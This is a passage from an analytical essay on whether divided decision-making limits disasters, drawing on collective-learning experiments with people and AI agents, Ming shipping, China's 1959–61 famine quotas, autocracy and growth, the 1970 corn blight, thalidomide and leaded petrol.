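Derex and Boyd attribute their disagreement with Mason and Watts to the structure of the two games. On Mason and Watts's map, a player could jump from any point to any other, so one lucky guess could get a group off a minor hill. In the remedy game, players could reach the best mixtures only after making the earlier discoveries, so random jumps didn't help.

*Impact of network structure on collective learning* describes an experiment in which competing data scientists could improve their own solutions only step by step but could copy anyone else's outright. Groups with less efficient networks found better solutions. Developing many crops and technologies is more like this task than like Mason and Watts's map, because a new crop variety takes years to develop but a farmer can buy the seed in a day.

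How people choose whom to copy also matters. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) reports simulations in which poorly connected groups did better when members copied whoever had the highest payoff, while well-connected groups did better when members copied the most common solution among their contacts. In a fully connected group, copying the most successful person seems the more dangerous of the two strategies, because everyone can copy a single early success at once.

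Another simulation, *Copy or collaborate?*, suggests that full connection is harmless if copying comes late. When members worked together on new solutions for at least one round before copying, fully connected groups beat groups arranged in a line on both average and best results. Like the experiment with intermittent contact, this suggests that a group needs to generate alternatives before it starts choosing among them.

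Dividing people into clusters can also reduce the variety of theories they produce. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2014) gave participants a detective problem in which they gathered clues and proposed theories. Groups in tightly clustered networks collected a wider range of facts, because their members duplicated less of one another's searching. They produced fewer distinct theories but still solved the problem best. Central figures can also help a group search. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration:exploitation problems*, a 1,620-person experiment, found that people in centralized networks learned from one another without herding, but only where information flowed both ways along each connection.

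Together, these studies support a narrower claim than Lazer and Friedman's. Fast communication is most likely to trap a group when members copy the current leader, good alternatives take many steps to develop, and the early steps look unrewarding.

### What is missing from the games

None of these tasks could cause an irreversible loss. A student who chose a poor remedy earned a few euros less, kept every ingredient and could try something different half a minute later. The fully connected groups only missed a gain. No player's choice could harm anyone else's result either, so the unilateralist's curse could not arise.

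The experimenters also showed scores immediately. No popular answer proved harmful only after the whole group had adopted it, whereas the farming method kills the soil after twenty years. Of the four conditions for dispersal to limit damage, the experiments mainly test whether choices stay independent. Random assignment makes them strong evidence on that point. Derex and Boyd's students could all decide for themselves, but the fully connected groups still stopped improving after less than twenty minutes of play.

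These experiments don't show how often whole societies behave like this, because small groups of strangers playing for an hour have no religions, armies or trade. Governments may copy a rival more eagerly than students copy each other, or may refuse to out of pride. The usual measures of success also fit the brake hypothesis poorly. Experimenters report a group's average or best answer, but protection from ruin depends on whether anyone is still using a different answer when the popular one fails, so a group with a lower average could be safer.

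Communication also spreads warnings, and these games leave little room to measure that benefit. A society facing a delayed danger would want new methods to spread slowly and warnings to spread fast. An experiment that only speeds up or slows down all communication cannot separate the effects of the two.

### Groups of AI agents

Researchers now run similar experiments on groups of AI agents, usually copies of one language model that exchange messages or results. Some of the findings match those for people. In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (2024), groups whose connections were partial and changing did better than fully connected groups and single models. According to the review *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), networks whose members are all of one type face a general trade-off. Short paths tend to speed up the use of known solutions, while redundancy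 and longer paths tend to preserve the variety that exploration needs.

In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents write more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a collection contains. Increasing the group from three agents to seven raised the score only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Assigned roles had a larger effect. Groups playing junior researchers of equal rank scored 8.1, compared with 4.7 for groups playing experts from different fields. An AI judge rated the experts' proposals slightly higher for quality, at 8.5 out of 10 compared with 7.9.

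Variety also depended on when the agents communicated. Groups began with more varied ideas if each agent wrote its own down before seeing anyone else's, and splitting agents into subgroups kept criticism going for longer. But agents running on GPT-5.1 stayed within a narrow range of ideas under every arrangement tested. With o1-mini, subgroups seemed to reduce variety, although the agents' roles were not held constant in that comparison.

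Shiiku and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, compared networks of people, networks of AI agents, and mixed networks. Over 25 rounds, participants in five-by-five grids chose a neighbour's story and elaborated on it. The human networks involved 625 people, the AI networks used GPT-4o, and the mixed networks were half AI and half human, with 254 people. The AI agents outperformed people at first, but *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) notes that their output became less varied over time. The mixed networks ended with more varied stories than the AI-only ones.

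People who use the same AI can become more alike without contacting each other. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* cites a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI help made individual writers more creative but their stories more similar. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) examines the effect of more people in a population adopting the same agent. It finds that variety is better preserved when people and the agent work together in smaller steps, and when the agents behave more diversely.

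He and colleagues observed the same problem among AI agents that had not yet exchanged any information. They had 16 copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an openly downloadable model, play Mason and Watts's game 480 times. The agents could start at any point on the map, but 7,677 of their 7,680 opening choices were at the exact centre. Because the agents shared this habit, almost every group started with a single idea.

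Adding one sentence that told agents to pick their first point at random raised the average payoff by 9.4 points, while the choice of network changed it by less than 3. With random starts, groups found a near-perfect spot in 62–76% of games, depending on the map's difficulty, compared with 25–54% without them. The agents still bunched together afterwards. They chose points close to a neighbour's previous choice 86% of the time, compared with 54% for people, and ended two or three map units apart, compared with about ten for people. Copying was also less closely linked to high payoffs among the agents than among people. He and colleagues tested only one model, which was well behind the strongest of late 2026, so newer agents may choose their first points and copy neighbours differently.

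## Statistical comparisons of centralized and divided states

People and AI agents in the experiments lost variety by copying one another, but a government can remove variety from a whole country with one order. Diamond argues this happened to Chinese shipping in the fifteenth century. From 1405 the Ming dynasty sent out seven "treasure fleets", with hundreds of ships and some 20,000 men, that sailed as far as East Africa. In Diamond's account, a new emperor then decided the ships were a waste of money and ordered the shipyards dismantled. China had only one emperor, so no rival ruler could keep the yards open.

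Columbus could take his plan from one court to another. Diamond counts six refusals in Italy, France, Portugal and Spain before the Spanish king and queen agreed. Prospect's *Disunity is strength* (1997), an earlier version of the argument, counts four. In both accounts the king and queen had already refused Columbus once, so it helped that he could ask again as well as ask elsewhere. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, Europe was a polyarchy, where one approval is enough. If five patrons each had an independent 20% chance of agreeing, there would be a 67% chance that at least one agreed.

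Harmful projects can also find sponsors when power is divided. Columbus's voyage led to the conquests of Cortés and Pizarro, which enriched Spain and destroyed the Aztec and Inca states. A single ruler of Europe who refused Columbus might have delayed those conquests. The story therefore suggests that division prevents missed opportunities, but it is poor evidence that it prevents disasters.

### What ended the treasure fleets

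Historians dispute much of the Chinese half of the story. Siu (2023), in *The Cessation of Zheng He's Voyages and the Beginning of Private Sailings*, attributes the end of the fleets to a long struggle over money between emperors and their officials. Emperor Yongle, who launched the voyages, made his officials fund them from taxes and put palace eunuchs in charge of the proceeds. In 1421, lightning set fire to three new palace halls. Yongle took the fire as a warning from Heaven and asked for criticism, and the officials persuaded him to stop the voyages. He restarted them in 1424 but died six months later, and his son cancelled them. Yongle's grandson Xuande sent out the last fleet in 1431. When Xuande died in 1435, an eight-year-old inherited the throne, and the officials who governed for him broke up the ocean-going ships or converted them for use in shallow water.

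In Siu's account, the emperors with the firmest hold on power wanted the voyages and a rival group inside the government blocked them, which is closer to a veto than to one man's whim. The account still supports part of Diamond's, because a decision made in the capital applied to the whole empire.

Diamond's claim that the decision was irreversible is weaker, because the Chinese people kept much of their maritime skill and trade after the state gave up its navy. *Oceans of History, Seas of Change* (Zurndorfer, 2016) reviews research showing that the island kingdom of Ryukyu kept building ships in the Chinese province of Fujian after 1435 and hiring Chinese sailors for them. Chinese merchants traded with Java and Borneo during the fifteenth century despite bans on private voyages, which dated from 1371, before the fleets existed. *Beyond Guns, Germs, and Steel*, an article about Asian sea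 powers, describes a later maritime empire under China's Zheng family.

It is also unclear what China lost. In The Wilson Quarterly's *The Ming Voyages*, the historian Robert Finlay argues that the fleets were a military instrument and that Yongle "had no interest in voyages of discovery". In *A Global Mission Refused*, Everdell surveys the explanations for China's withdrawal and calls them all tentative.

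### China and Europe over eighteen centuries

Ko and colleagues compare China and Europe using long records of population, war and taxes. Between AD 0 and 1800, a single authority ruled China for 1,008 years. Europe had 37 states in 600, 61 in 900 and 114 in 1300.

They attribute this contrast to the directions from which each region was attacked. China's main danger was nomadic cavalry from the steppe to its north. An empire could meet that threat with one large army near the frontier, without also paying for armies to hold off other Chinese states. Europe's attackers came from several sides, including Vikings from the north, Magyars from the east and Arabs from the south, and no single capital could be close to every frontier. In the Chinese records, one more nomadic attack per decade is associated with a long-run rise of 6 to 8 percentage points in the probability that China was unified.

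Unity had advantages. In 1750 the average European paid 58 grams of silver in tax and the average Chinese person paid 12. The European tax equaled 27% of the cost of bare subsistence, and the Chinese tax 6%. Ko and colleagues argue that light taxes and the absence of wars between neighbouring states let China's economy and population grow faster in peacetime.

China's collapses were also deeper. Its population fell by about a third, or 30 million people, during the Mongol invasions of the thirteenth century, and perhaps by another quarter when the Mongol dynasty fell. By very rough estimates, five wars in China before 1750 killed more than five million people each, compared with two in Europe. After the fall of Rome, Europe as a whole had only one major population collapse, the Black Death.

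The populations of China and Europe fluctuated about equally up to AD 400, when empires ruled both regions, and between 400 and 600, when both were fragmented. China's population became visibly more volatile than Europe's only after China had reunified and Europe had not. This timing is the best evidence in the study that political structure mattered, because China was close to the steppe throughout. But the series that covers both regions has figures only every 50, 100 or 200 years, so the six centuries of similarity contain at most a dozen intervals.

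The mechanism in Ko and colleagues' study is exposure to invasion. The study describes a common-cause failure, because every region of a unified China depended on the same army and treasury. In Europe, several states guarded different parts of the continent, and the defeat of one left the others standing. Ko and colleagues don't claim that emperors made worse decisions than kings, so their study offers little evidence about rulers' errors.

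A permanently divided China might have suffered just as much, because China was more exposed than Europe to nomadic invasion. Guangzhou, in China's far south, is almost as close to the steppe as Vienna is, and of seven major waves of nomadic invasion since the first century, six reached China and two reached Europe. In the worst case, the Mongol invasion, China was already divided between the Jin dynasty in the north and the Song in the south, and both fell.

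Population records also become less reliable when a state collapses, because it stops counting people properly. Official Chinese figures show the population falling from more than 50 million to 7 million in the third century, but Ko and colleagues prefer a modern estimate that puts the low point at 23 million.

### How fixed grain quotas worked in China's famine

China's famine of 1959–61 is better evidence about decisions, because the central government's rules caused much of the damage. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, give estimates of 16.5 to 45 million deaths, more than in any other famine on record. The famine struck during the Great Leap Forward, a campaign for rapid industrialization and collective farming. The state had banned private grain stores and markets, and villagers ate in communal kitchens and could not legally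 move to places with more food.

Food production per head fell by about 15% in 1959, and the government then took a larger share of the harvest than the year before. Meng and colleagues calculate that the countryside as a whole still kept 2,329 calories per person per day. They put the amount needed to prevent mass death at 804 calories, and the amount needed for heavy work and healthy children at 1,871. Tens of millions could starve only if the food was very unevenly distributed.

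In the first two years of the famine, death rates were higher in provinces that grew more food per person, which was not true in ordinary years.

Meng and colleagues trace this to the way the state set grain quotas. Officials fixed each region's quota at the start of the year, using an estimate of its coming harvest. They based the estimate on earlier harvests, often two or more years old, because checking the figures took a long time. The state aimed to take everything above what villagers needed, so productive regions gave up a larger share. The quota stayed the same even if the harvest fell short.

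In one example from the study, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tons of food to survive. There is a 20% chance that both regions lose a fifth of their crop to a poor harvest. The government sets quotas so that all three places can expect the same amount, 134 tons.

| Tons of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Poor harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
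| Average expected harvest | 240 | 163 | 0 |
| Quota taken | 106 | 29 | none |
| Left to eat in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left to eat in a poor year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In a poor year, Region A grows far more than Region B but ends up with less. Its harvest falls by 50 tons, compared with 34 in Region B, but its quota stays the same. Region A starves although the country has 336 tons, enough for 112 tons in each place.

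Meng and colleagues measured the effect in real provinces by estimating the gap between the harvest the government would have expected and the one farmers brought in. Death rates rose with the size of this gap. They compared the deaths predicted from the actual gaps with those predicted if every gap had been zero, and attributed 32–43% of the famine's excess deaths to the quota system. If that share holds for the whole country, it amounts to about 5 to 19 million deaths.

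Official harvest figures from the period are unreliable, so the researchers rebuilt them from weather, soil, land area and rural population. They also checked the pattern against the 1990 census, where unusually small age groups mark the counties that suffered most. Political zeal does not explain the result, since productive provinces were, if anything, less zealous in carrying out the Great Leap Forward. Where the gap was large, the state both took too much grain and was slow to send any back. The estimate combines these two effects, which the data cannot separate.

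### What better information would have changed

China's government was poorly informed as well as centralized. A committee of about seven people made nearly all decisions on grain for the whole country. Villages had few telephones, and war had damaged the transport network. A political purge in 1957 removed many of the statisticians who projected harvests.

If the government in the example had received prompt, accurate harvest figures and been willing to use them, it could have taken 88 tons from Region A and 24 from Region B, and nobody would have starved. Meng and colleagues find a similar result for the real provinces. When expected and actual harvests match, their model gives a death rate of 10.3 per thousand, close to the rate of 10.7 in the three years before the famine.

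Local officials under-reported harvests to keep grain for their villages or themselves, and over-reported them to meet targets and win promotion. A quota fixed in advance gave them less reason to do either, so fixing quotas was partly a defence against false reports. To make quotas flexible, the government would have needed figures that did not come from the officials it was rewarding and punishing, as well as faster measurements of harvests.

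China's leaders also had warnings that they did not use. In 1957 Mao told party members not to repeat "Stalin's mistake" of taking too much grain from peasants. Up to 6.5 million people had died in the Soviet famine of 1932–33, which also hit productive regions hardest. At a party meeting in July 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, expressed concern about a possible famine. The government ignored this concern when it procured grain that autumn, partly because other leaders did not believe that harvests were falling. The Soviet failure had been visible for 25 years, but the leaders who could have acted on it held power over anyone who raised it.

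Villagers knew they were hungry, but they had no right to keep, sell or buy grain, or to leave. When the government began to relax its rules in 1960, households could again store and cook their own food and plant sweet potatoes for themselves, and officials sometimes ignored illegal trade. These changes saved lives, although they did not make the central government any better informed.

A centralized system with poor information can still avoid famine if it leaves people enough spare food, and later Chinese policy also relied on this margin. The government kept its system of fixed quotas but cut its share of production from almost 30% in 1960 to about 10% by 1965. For the next twenty years the share stayed between 6% and 19%. China had several more drops in production of 5–10% per head and no further famine, although none of those drops was as large as the one in 1959.

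In 1961 the government also sent large amounts of grain to the countryside, drew down its reserves and switched from exporting grain to importing it. It could import grain because other countries had food to sell, which is the clearest support for the brake hypothesis in this case. A world government that had imposed the same quotas everywhere, and met the same fall in production, would have had nobody to buy from.

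Decentralized decision-making does not prevent famine by itself. In Bengal in 1943, people starved partly because rural labourers could not afford food from regions that had a surplus. More than 60% of the roughly 70 million famine deaths in the twentieth century occurred in non-market economies, but many millions of people also died where markets were allowed to operate.

### Growth under autocracy

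Researchers study famines because they were disasters, but comparisons of economic growth also include ordinary countries. These comparisons can test Sah's argument that results vary more when fewer people decide. Almeida and Ferreira (2002), in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*, found that growth rates vary more in centralized societies, both between countries and over time within a country. Autocracies were more likely to be among both the best and worst performers.

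Knutsen (2018), in *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, confirmed that economic outcomes vary more among autocracies than among democracies, using data on 184 countries, some of it going back to 1789. The successful autocracies include Taiwan and South Korea, which at times grew by more than 10% a year under dictators, and the failures include Zaire under Mobutu. In other tests, the spread was wider among autocracies even when richer countries were left out, so the stability of wealthy democracies cannot be the whole explanation.

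Comparing growth before and after a change of leader cannot show whether rulers caused the wider spread, since rulers often lose power because the economy is doing badly. In 2005 the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken avoided this problem by studying only leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. As Knutsen recounts, growth changed after the deaths of autocrats but not after the deaths of democratic leaders, and it seemed to change more when the autocrat had faced fewer constraints. This is the strongest evidence that concentrated power makes a country's results depend on one person.

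Easterly found in *Benevolent Autocrats* that growth varies far more within a single leader's time in office than between leaders, especially in autocracies. This is compatible with the finding that rulers affect growth, because a ruler can change a country's average growth by a percentage point or two while wars, export prices and bad statistics move the annual figure by much more. But if Easterly is right, most of the extra variation in growth under autocracy comes from something other than who is in charge.

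The idea that some autocrats plan for the long term while others loot is a poor explanation for autocracies' record at the top of the growth tables. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025) tested it on more than 100 countries between 1960 and 2019, inferring governments' priorities from their results, and found that democracies were more oriented toward the long term on average. An earlier version with the same title (Monteforte, Temple and Millemaci) reports that a larger share of democracies passed any given level of long-term orientation. Autocracies therefore had a larger share of short-sighted governments and no larger share of far-sighted ones.

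Knutsen also found that autocracies with stronger legislatures, or with a broader group of supporters to satisfy, did not grow faster. Sah and Stiglitz's model predicts that centralization changes the spread of results but not the average, so this finding about average growth does not count against sharing power.

Two measurement problems affect all this work. Autocracies tend to exaggerate their growth, and if some exaggerate more than others, their growth rates will look more varied than they are. Regime type is also a rough stand-in for the number of decision-makers, because a democracy can run its schools, police and taxes from the capital and a dictatorship can leave many decisions to its provinces.

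### Experiments within a centralized state

China is the best-known example of a dictatorship that lets provinces differ, and the practice has old precedents. Siu describes how the Ming court relaxed its sailing bans one region at a time. In 1431 it refused a request from Zhejiang province to let coastal residents fish in nearby waters, but in 1437 it approved the same request from another region. Coastal shipping became legal in Fujian after 1452 and in Zhejiang after 1472. Local officials tolerated smuggling and often took part in it, until the court formally allowed private overseas trade in 1567. This loosening also harmed others, as piracy grew with the illegal trade. In 1449 a rebel fleet of more than 300 ships besieged Guangzhou, and the court then tightened its bans again.

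Communist China has used local trials more deliberately. In late 1978, farmers in the village of Xiaogang secretly divided their collective's land among households. Provincial leaders tolerated similar arrangements, harvests rose, and within about five years the central government had accepted household farming almost everywhere. In 1980 the central government opened four special economic zones on the coast, including Shenzhen, where foreign companies could operate under rules that did not apply elsewhere. The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann calls this method "experimentation under hierarchy". The central government has different places try different policies, some of which originate locally.

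These trials can show that a policy doesn't work before the whole country adopts it, and some divided societies don't catch failures that early. But if a trial takes place in a rich district, or if local officials put extra money and effort into making it succeed, its results may be a poor guide to how the policy would work elsewhere. Officials who hope for promotion have a reason to make a trial look good, just as they once had a reason to inflate harvest reports.

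A larger weakness is that provinces in a centralized state need permission to differ. They can try different things while the leadership is unsure what works, but the leadership can end the variety once it is certain. Local zeal still varied during the Great Leap Forward, but no province could opt out of the grain quotas, whereas an independent neighbour could have refused without permission.

### Few independent cases

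The comparison between China and Europe spans eighteen hundred years but only two regions, and the centuries within each are not independent observations, so the data may amount to a single comparison. Each Chinese dynasty inherited institutions from earlier ones, such as the examinations that weakened local aristocracies and made later reunification easier. Europe's early division let the Catholic Church and independent cities grow, and they helped keep Europe divided.

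The 184 countries in the modern data are also not independent cases, because they lived through the same world wars and depressions and copied one another's institutions. China's leaders took collective farming from the Soviet Union, so the two great famines partly resulted from the same policy. The effects of centralization are also hard to separate from those of other causes, such as a weak bureaucracy. Mao's government combined great power with a weak bureaucracy, and Knutsen cites evidence that autocracies with capable administrations grow faster than those without.

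Jones and Olken's study and the comparison of Chinese provinces handle these problems best, because each looks at changes or differences within countries. Both address narrower questions than the brake hypothesis. Leaders' deaths show that one person can affect a country's growth for some years. The provincial comparison shows how a central rule killed people, but it can't compare China with the same country without that rule.

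The data in these studies can suggest that concentrated power produces more extreme results inside a country, but they include no state that governed everyone. The Ming emperors, Stalin and Mao all had neighbours who followed other policies, and even the worst collapses ended in recovery.

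## Case histories of crops and technologies adopted almost everywhere

A few crops and products have spread to nearly every country, farther than any empire, because millions of people separately made the same choice. Each buyer or firm usually had a good reason, such as a lower price, a bigger harvest or the need to use what everyone else was using. In American corn, the reason was the cost of pulling tassels off plants.

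### The American corn blight of 1970

By the end of the 1930s, farmers throughout the Midwest's Corn Belt were planting hybrid seed, which seed firms produce by crossing two inbred lines. A corn plant can fertilize itself because it has male flowers in its tassel and female flowers on its ears. To ensure a cross, firms planted the two lines side by side and paid workers to pull the tassels off one line before it shed pollen.

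In the 1940s breeders found a Texas corn that made no working pollen. A corn plant inherits this trait from its female parent through the cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus. A firm that bred this "Texas cytoplasm" into its female lines no longer had to detassel them, and a gene from the male parent made the farmer's crop fertile again. Breeders knew of other sources of male sterility, but the Texas type became popular because it stayed sterile in hot weather, as Shike explains in *When the Corn Died*. Seed firms had thin profit margins, so any firm that kept paying for detasselling was at a disadvantage.

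Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem* estimates that 85–90% of American corn contained Texas cytoplasm by 1970. Nobody had ordered this, and the crop still looked varied. *Genetic Vulnerability and Crop Diversity*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, lists 197 publicly released inbred lines in 1969, but hybrids made from six of them covered at least 71% of the land. Hybrids with different names, parents and makers could all have the same cytoplasm, and one shared trait is enough to expose otherwise dissimilar plants to the same disease.

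Two plant breeders in the Philippines reported in 1962 and 1965 that a leaf fungus was damaging corn lines with Texas cytoplasm. *Corn Disease Panics Stock Market, U.S. President* (Doyle, 2001) describes how two American scientists checked and discounted these reports. Donald Duvick of Pioneer Hi-Bred, the largest hybrid seed firm, suspected that Philippine conditions had weakened the plants. Art Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, tested the same lines in 1963 and found no difference between Texas and normal cytoplasm. But his tests did not include the strain later named race T, which devastates corn with Texas cytoplasm.

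Another warning came from the Wisconsin pathologist Gayle Worf, who recalls in the University of Wisconsin's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025) that he found an unfamiliar disease, yellow leaf blight, in a seed field in 1967. Worf and Deane Arny planted pairs of inbred lines that differed only in their cytoplasm, and only those with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible. At a meeting in the autumn of 1968, Worf suggested that seed producers return to normal cytoplasm for the most exposed sites. The trade's chief distributor of inbred lines stood up and demanded, "Young man, do you know what you are saying?" Worf wrote this down half a century later, so the details may be unreliable. According to Doyle, at least one firm, Funk Brothers, did switch back to an older kind of hybrid after noticing in 1968 that the popular ones were becoming more vulnerable.

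Race T appeared in scattered fields in Illinois, Indiana and Iowa in 1969, when the next year's seed was already in storage. In the spring of 1970 Hooker wrote that the cytoplasm of American corn was "essentially uniform" and exposed to a fungus that could cause an epidemic. By then the epidemic had begun in Florida. Moist winds carried the spores to Kentucky and Missouri and then into the Corn Belt, and by late August the disease had reached Minnesota and Ontario. Farmers, who could change their seed only once a year, faced a fungus that could produce a new generation every ten days.

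In July the government had forecast 83.1 bushels of corn per acre, but farmers harvested 71.7. The total crop was about 700 million bushels, or roughly 15%, below the forecast 4.8 billion. Some southern states lost more than half their corn. Shike puts the national loss at 25%, well above the other estimates, and even the usual figure is uncertain because drought caused part of the shortfall. The drought also limited the epidemic by slowing the fungus in the western Corn Belt.

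Farmers lost about $1 billion, but Americans did not go hungry, because they fed much of their corn to animals and could draw on other grains and on surpluses from earlier years. The biologist Garrison Wilkes, whom Doyle quotes, pointed out that such a failure would have been disastrous in Guatemala or Kenya, where people got half their calories from corn.

Recovery was possible because seed with normal cytoplasm still existed. Breeders had to keep it because a male-sterile line cannot pollinate itself and is maintained by crossing it with a fertile twin that has normal cytoplasm. Firms grew extra seed over the winter in Hawaii, Mexico and Argentina, and in 1971 the industry returned to detasselling, as Bruns (2017) recounts in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*. Doyle reports that there was enough new resistant seed for only about 23% of the 1971 crop. Shike, who includes partly resistant seed,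 puts the share at about half. Firms sent much of the resistant seed to the South and to the worst-hit parts of the Corn Belt, and sold susceptible seed in cooler, drier states.

Bauer considers weather the main reason the blight did little damage in 1971. A warm, dry spring let farmers plant early, and a cool, dry spell from mid-July to mid-August held the fungus back until much of the crop was nearly mature. About 55% of the Corn Belt's acreage had slight or mild infection, but yields that year set a record. There was not enough resistant seed for everyone until 1972, so a hot, wet summer in 1971 could have caused a second large loss.

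### Bad luck or a predictable failure?

Textbooks often present the epidemic as a blunder by breeders who ignored the dangers of uniformity. Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024), in *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, call it an unlucky result of a useful technology and stress that it lasted only one year. Hooker offered a similar defence in 1971. In almost every other known crop disease, resistance depended on genes in the nucleus, so breeders had little reason to worry about the cytoplasm.

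Others doubt that the loss was exceptional. *Blight is right*, a blog post on the dispute, relays a challenge from a commenter who once showed crop researchers about 70 years of changes in national yields without the dates. None of them could identify 1970. The year is easier to see on a graph that removes the long-term rise in yields, but the drought of 1988 and the floods of 1993 did more damage. *Blight is right* replies that the weather in 1970 was fine, so disease must explain the drop, but this is hard to reconcile with the drought that Bauer describes.

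Bad luck seems an incomplete explanation for the race T epidemic. Condon, Elliott and colleagues (2018), in *Clues to an Evolutionary Mystery*, found the genes for race T's toxin in ancestral species of fungus, which suggests that the genes are far older than Texas corn. The fungus behind Wisconsin's yellow leaf blight attacked the same cytoplasm and emerged at about the same time. Since two fungi exploited the same weakness within a few years, it seems likely that some such disease would eventually have struck the 46 million acres of susceptible corn, though breeders could not have known which one or when.

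Some countries were slow to learn from the American epidemic. According to *Recent advances in the population biology and management of maize*, breeders in South Africa withdrew Texas cytoplasm after an outbreak there in 1974.

### Potatoes, bananas and later harvests

In the 1840s about three million Irish people lived mainly on potatoes, and many of them grew one variety, the Lumper. Poor tenants depended on it because a tiny plot of it could feed a family. Farmers grow potatoes from pieces of tuber, so the plants of one variety are clones. Potato blight, a disease from the Americas, arrived in 1845 and ruined most of the crop in 1846. About a million people died and at least another million emigrated. The British government made matters worse, for example by closing its soup kitchens in 1847 while the hunger continued. The famine eased around 1852, but growers had no effective spray against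 blight until the 1880s.

Sidik's *Next pandemic could strike crops not people* states that the American corn blight of 1970 destroyed more calories than the Irish potato blight. Uniformity caused both crop failures, but the number of deaths depended on what food was left and who could afford it.

The banana trade has twice depended on a single cloned variety. Until the 1950s exporters relied on the Gros Michel, which a soil fungus gradually destroyed across Latin America. They replaced it with the Cavendish, which resisted the fungus and now supplies nearly all exported bananas. A newer strain of the fungus, Tropical Race 4, kills Cavendish plants. It has spread from Asia to Africa and reached Colombia in 2019. The fungus travels mostly in soil and planting material, so quarantine can slow it, but exporters have no substitute as convenient as the Cavendish was in the 1950s.

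Genetic diversity did not save the American chestnut, because almost all the trees were susceptible to a fungus from Asia that virtually wiped them out in the first half of the twentieth century. The National Research Council's chapter calls such cases unusual. More often, breeders put the same resistance gene into many varieties, and a pest that overcomes it can attack them all. *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens* describes a close parallel in oats to the corn blight, where a gene that breeders had introduced fewer than 30 years earlier made the crop susceptible to Victoria blight. Rice breeders ran a similar risk in 1983 and 1984, when 38% of the female parents in the world's rice breeding traced back to one variety.

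By one measure, American corn became more varied after 1970, as the share of land planted with hybrids from the six leading lines fell from 71% in 1969 to 43% in 1980. But a comparison of the hybrids on sale in 1981 and 1986 found no gain in genetic diversity, because many hybrids with different names had closely related parents. In a 1981 survey, only 5% of corn breeders called vulnerability a major problem. Most trusted the industry to replace a failing variety quickly, as it had in 1972. That strategy is reasonable for a country with many seed firms and large reserves, but riskier for a country such as Bangladesh, where one wheat variety covered 67% of the wheat land in 1984 and seed agencies had less capacity to replace it.

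Even an accurate warning may do little to change what farmers plant. In 1977 a researcher calculated that pinto beans had the highest epidemic risk of any dry bean in the United States. Within five growing seasons a fungus called rust struck Colorado and Wyoming, cutting yields there by 25–50% in 1981 and 1982. Most pinto growers had kept planting susceptible varieties until the epidemic, and several years later those varieties still occupied 40% of the pinto land in parts of three states. A farmer who gives up a profitable variety bears the whole cost, but the disease can still spread from neighbours' fields.

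### Thalidomide

The West German firm Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative, in October 1957. It reached 46 countries, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. The drug damages embryos in the early weeks of pregnancy, and more than 10,000 children were born with missing or shortened limbs and other injuries. Doctors did not identify the cause until late 1961, when Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney separately linked the injuries to thalidomide. Grünenthal withdrew the drug that November, but sales continued into 1962 in Canada and Japan.

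An American company applied for permission to sell thalidomide in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, found the evidence of safety inadequate and repeatedly asked for more. Early in 1961 she read that British patients had developed nerve damage, and she began to ask what the drug might do to a fetus. The United States had still not approved thalidomide when news of the birth defects came from Germany. The company had already given tablets to about 20,000 American patients in loosely supervised trials, and the agency later counted 17 affected births. East Germany also refused the drug.

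Each country's regulator could protect its own population whatever other countries did, because a pill does not spread by itself. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, the firm could try to sell the drug in many countries, but in some it needed a second approval. Many countries gave no such protection, including West Germany and Britain, where no law required a company to prove a drug safe before selling it. The American refusal depended heavily on one reviewer, and it protected about 180 million people because that reviewer's agency had authority over the whole country.

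Thalidomide's harm was also easier to catch early because the injuries were visible at birth. Those caused by diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, took much longer to appear. American doctors prescribed it to pregnant women from the 1940s to prevent miscarriage, with the Food and Drug Administration's approval. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the patients' daughters, who were by then teenagers or young women. Millions of mothers and children had been exposed, and doctors in other countries had adopted the same treatment.

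### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. Sales began in 1923. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, and in 1924 several workers died while making the additive. New York City and other places suspended sales, but in 1926 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban. It did warn that wider use might cause slower harm, and called for more research.

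For the next forty years, much of that research came from Robert Kehoe, a scientist paid by the industry, who maintained that the exposure to lead was safe. Governments, refiners and motorists in many countries made separate decisions, but they relied on the same reassurance. By about 1970, most of the world's petrol contained lead. Exposure lowers children's intelligence and raises adults' risk of heart disease, but the effect on any one person is usually too small to notice. It was also hard to find unexposed people for comparison. The geochemist Clair Patterson argued in 1965 that the amount of lead doctors considered normal in people's bodies was far above the natural level.

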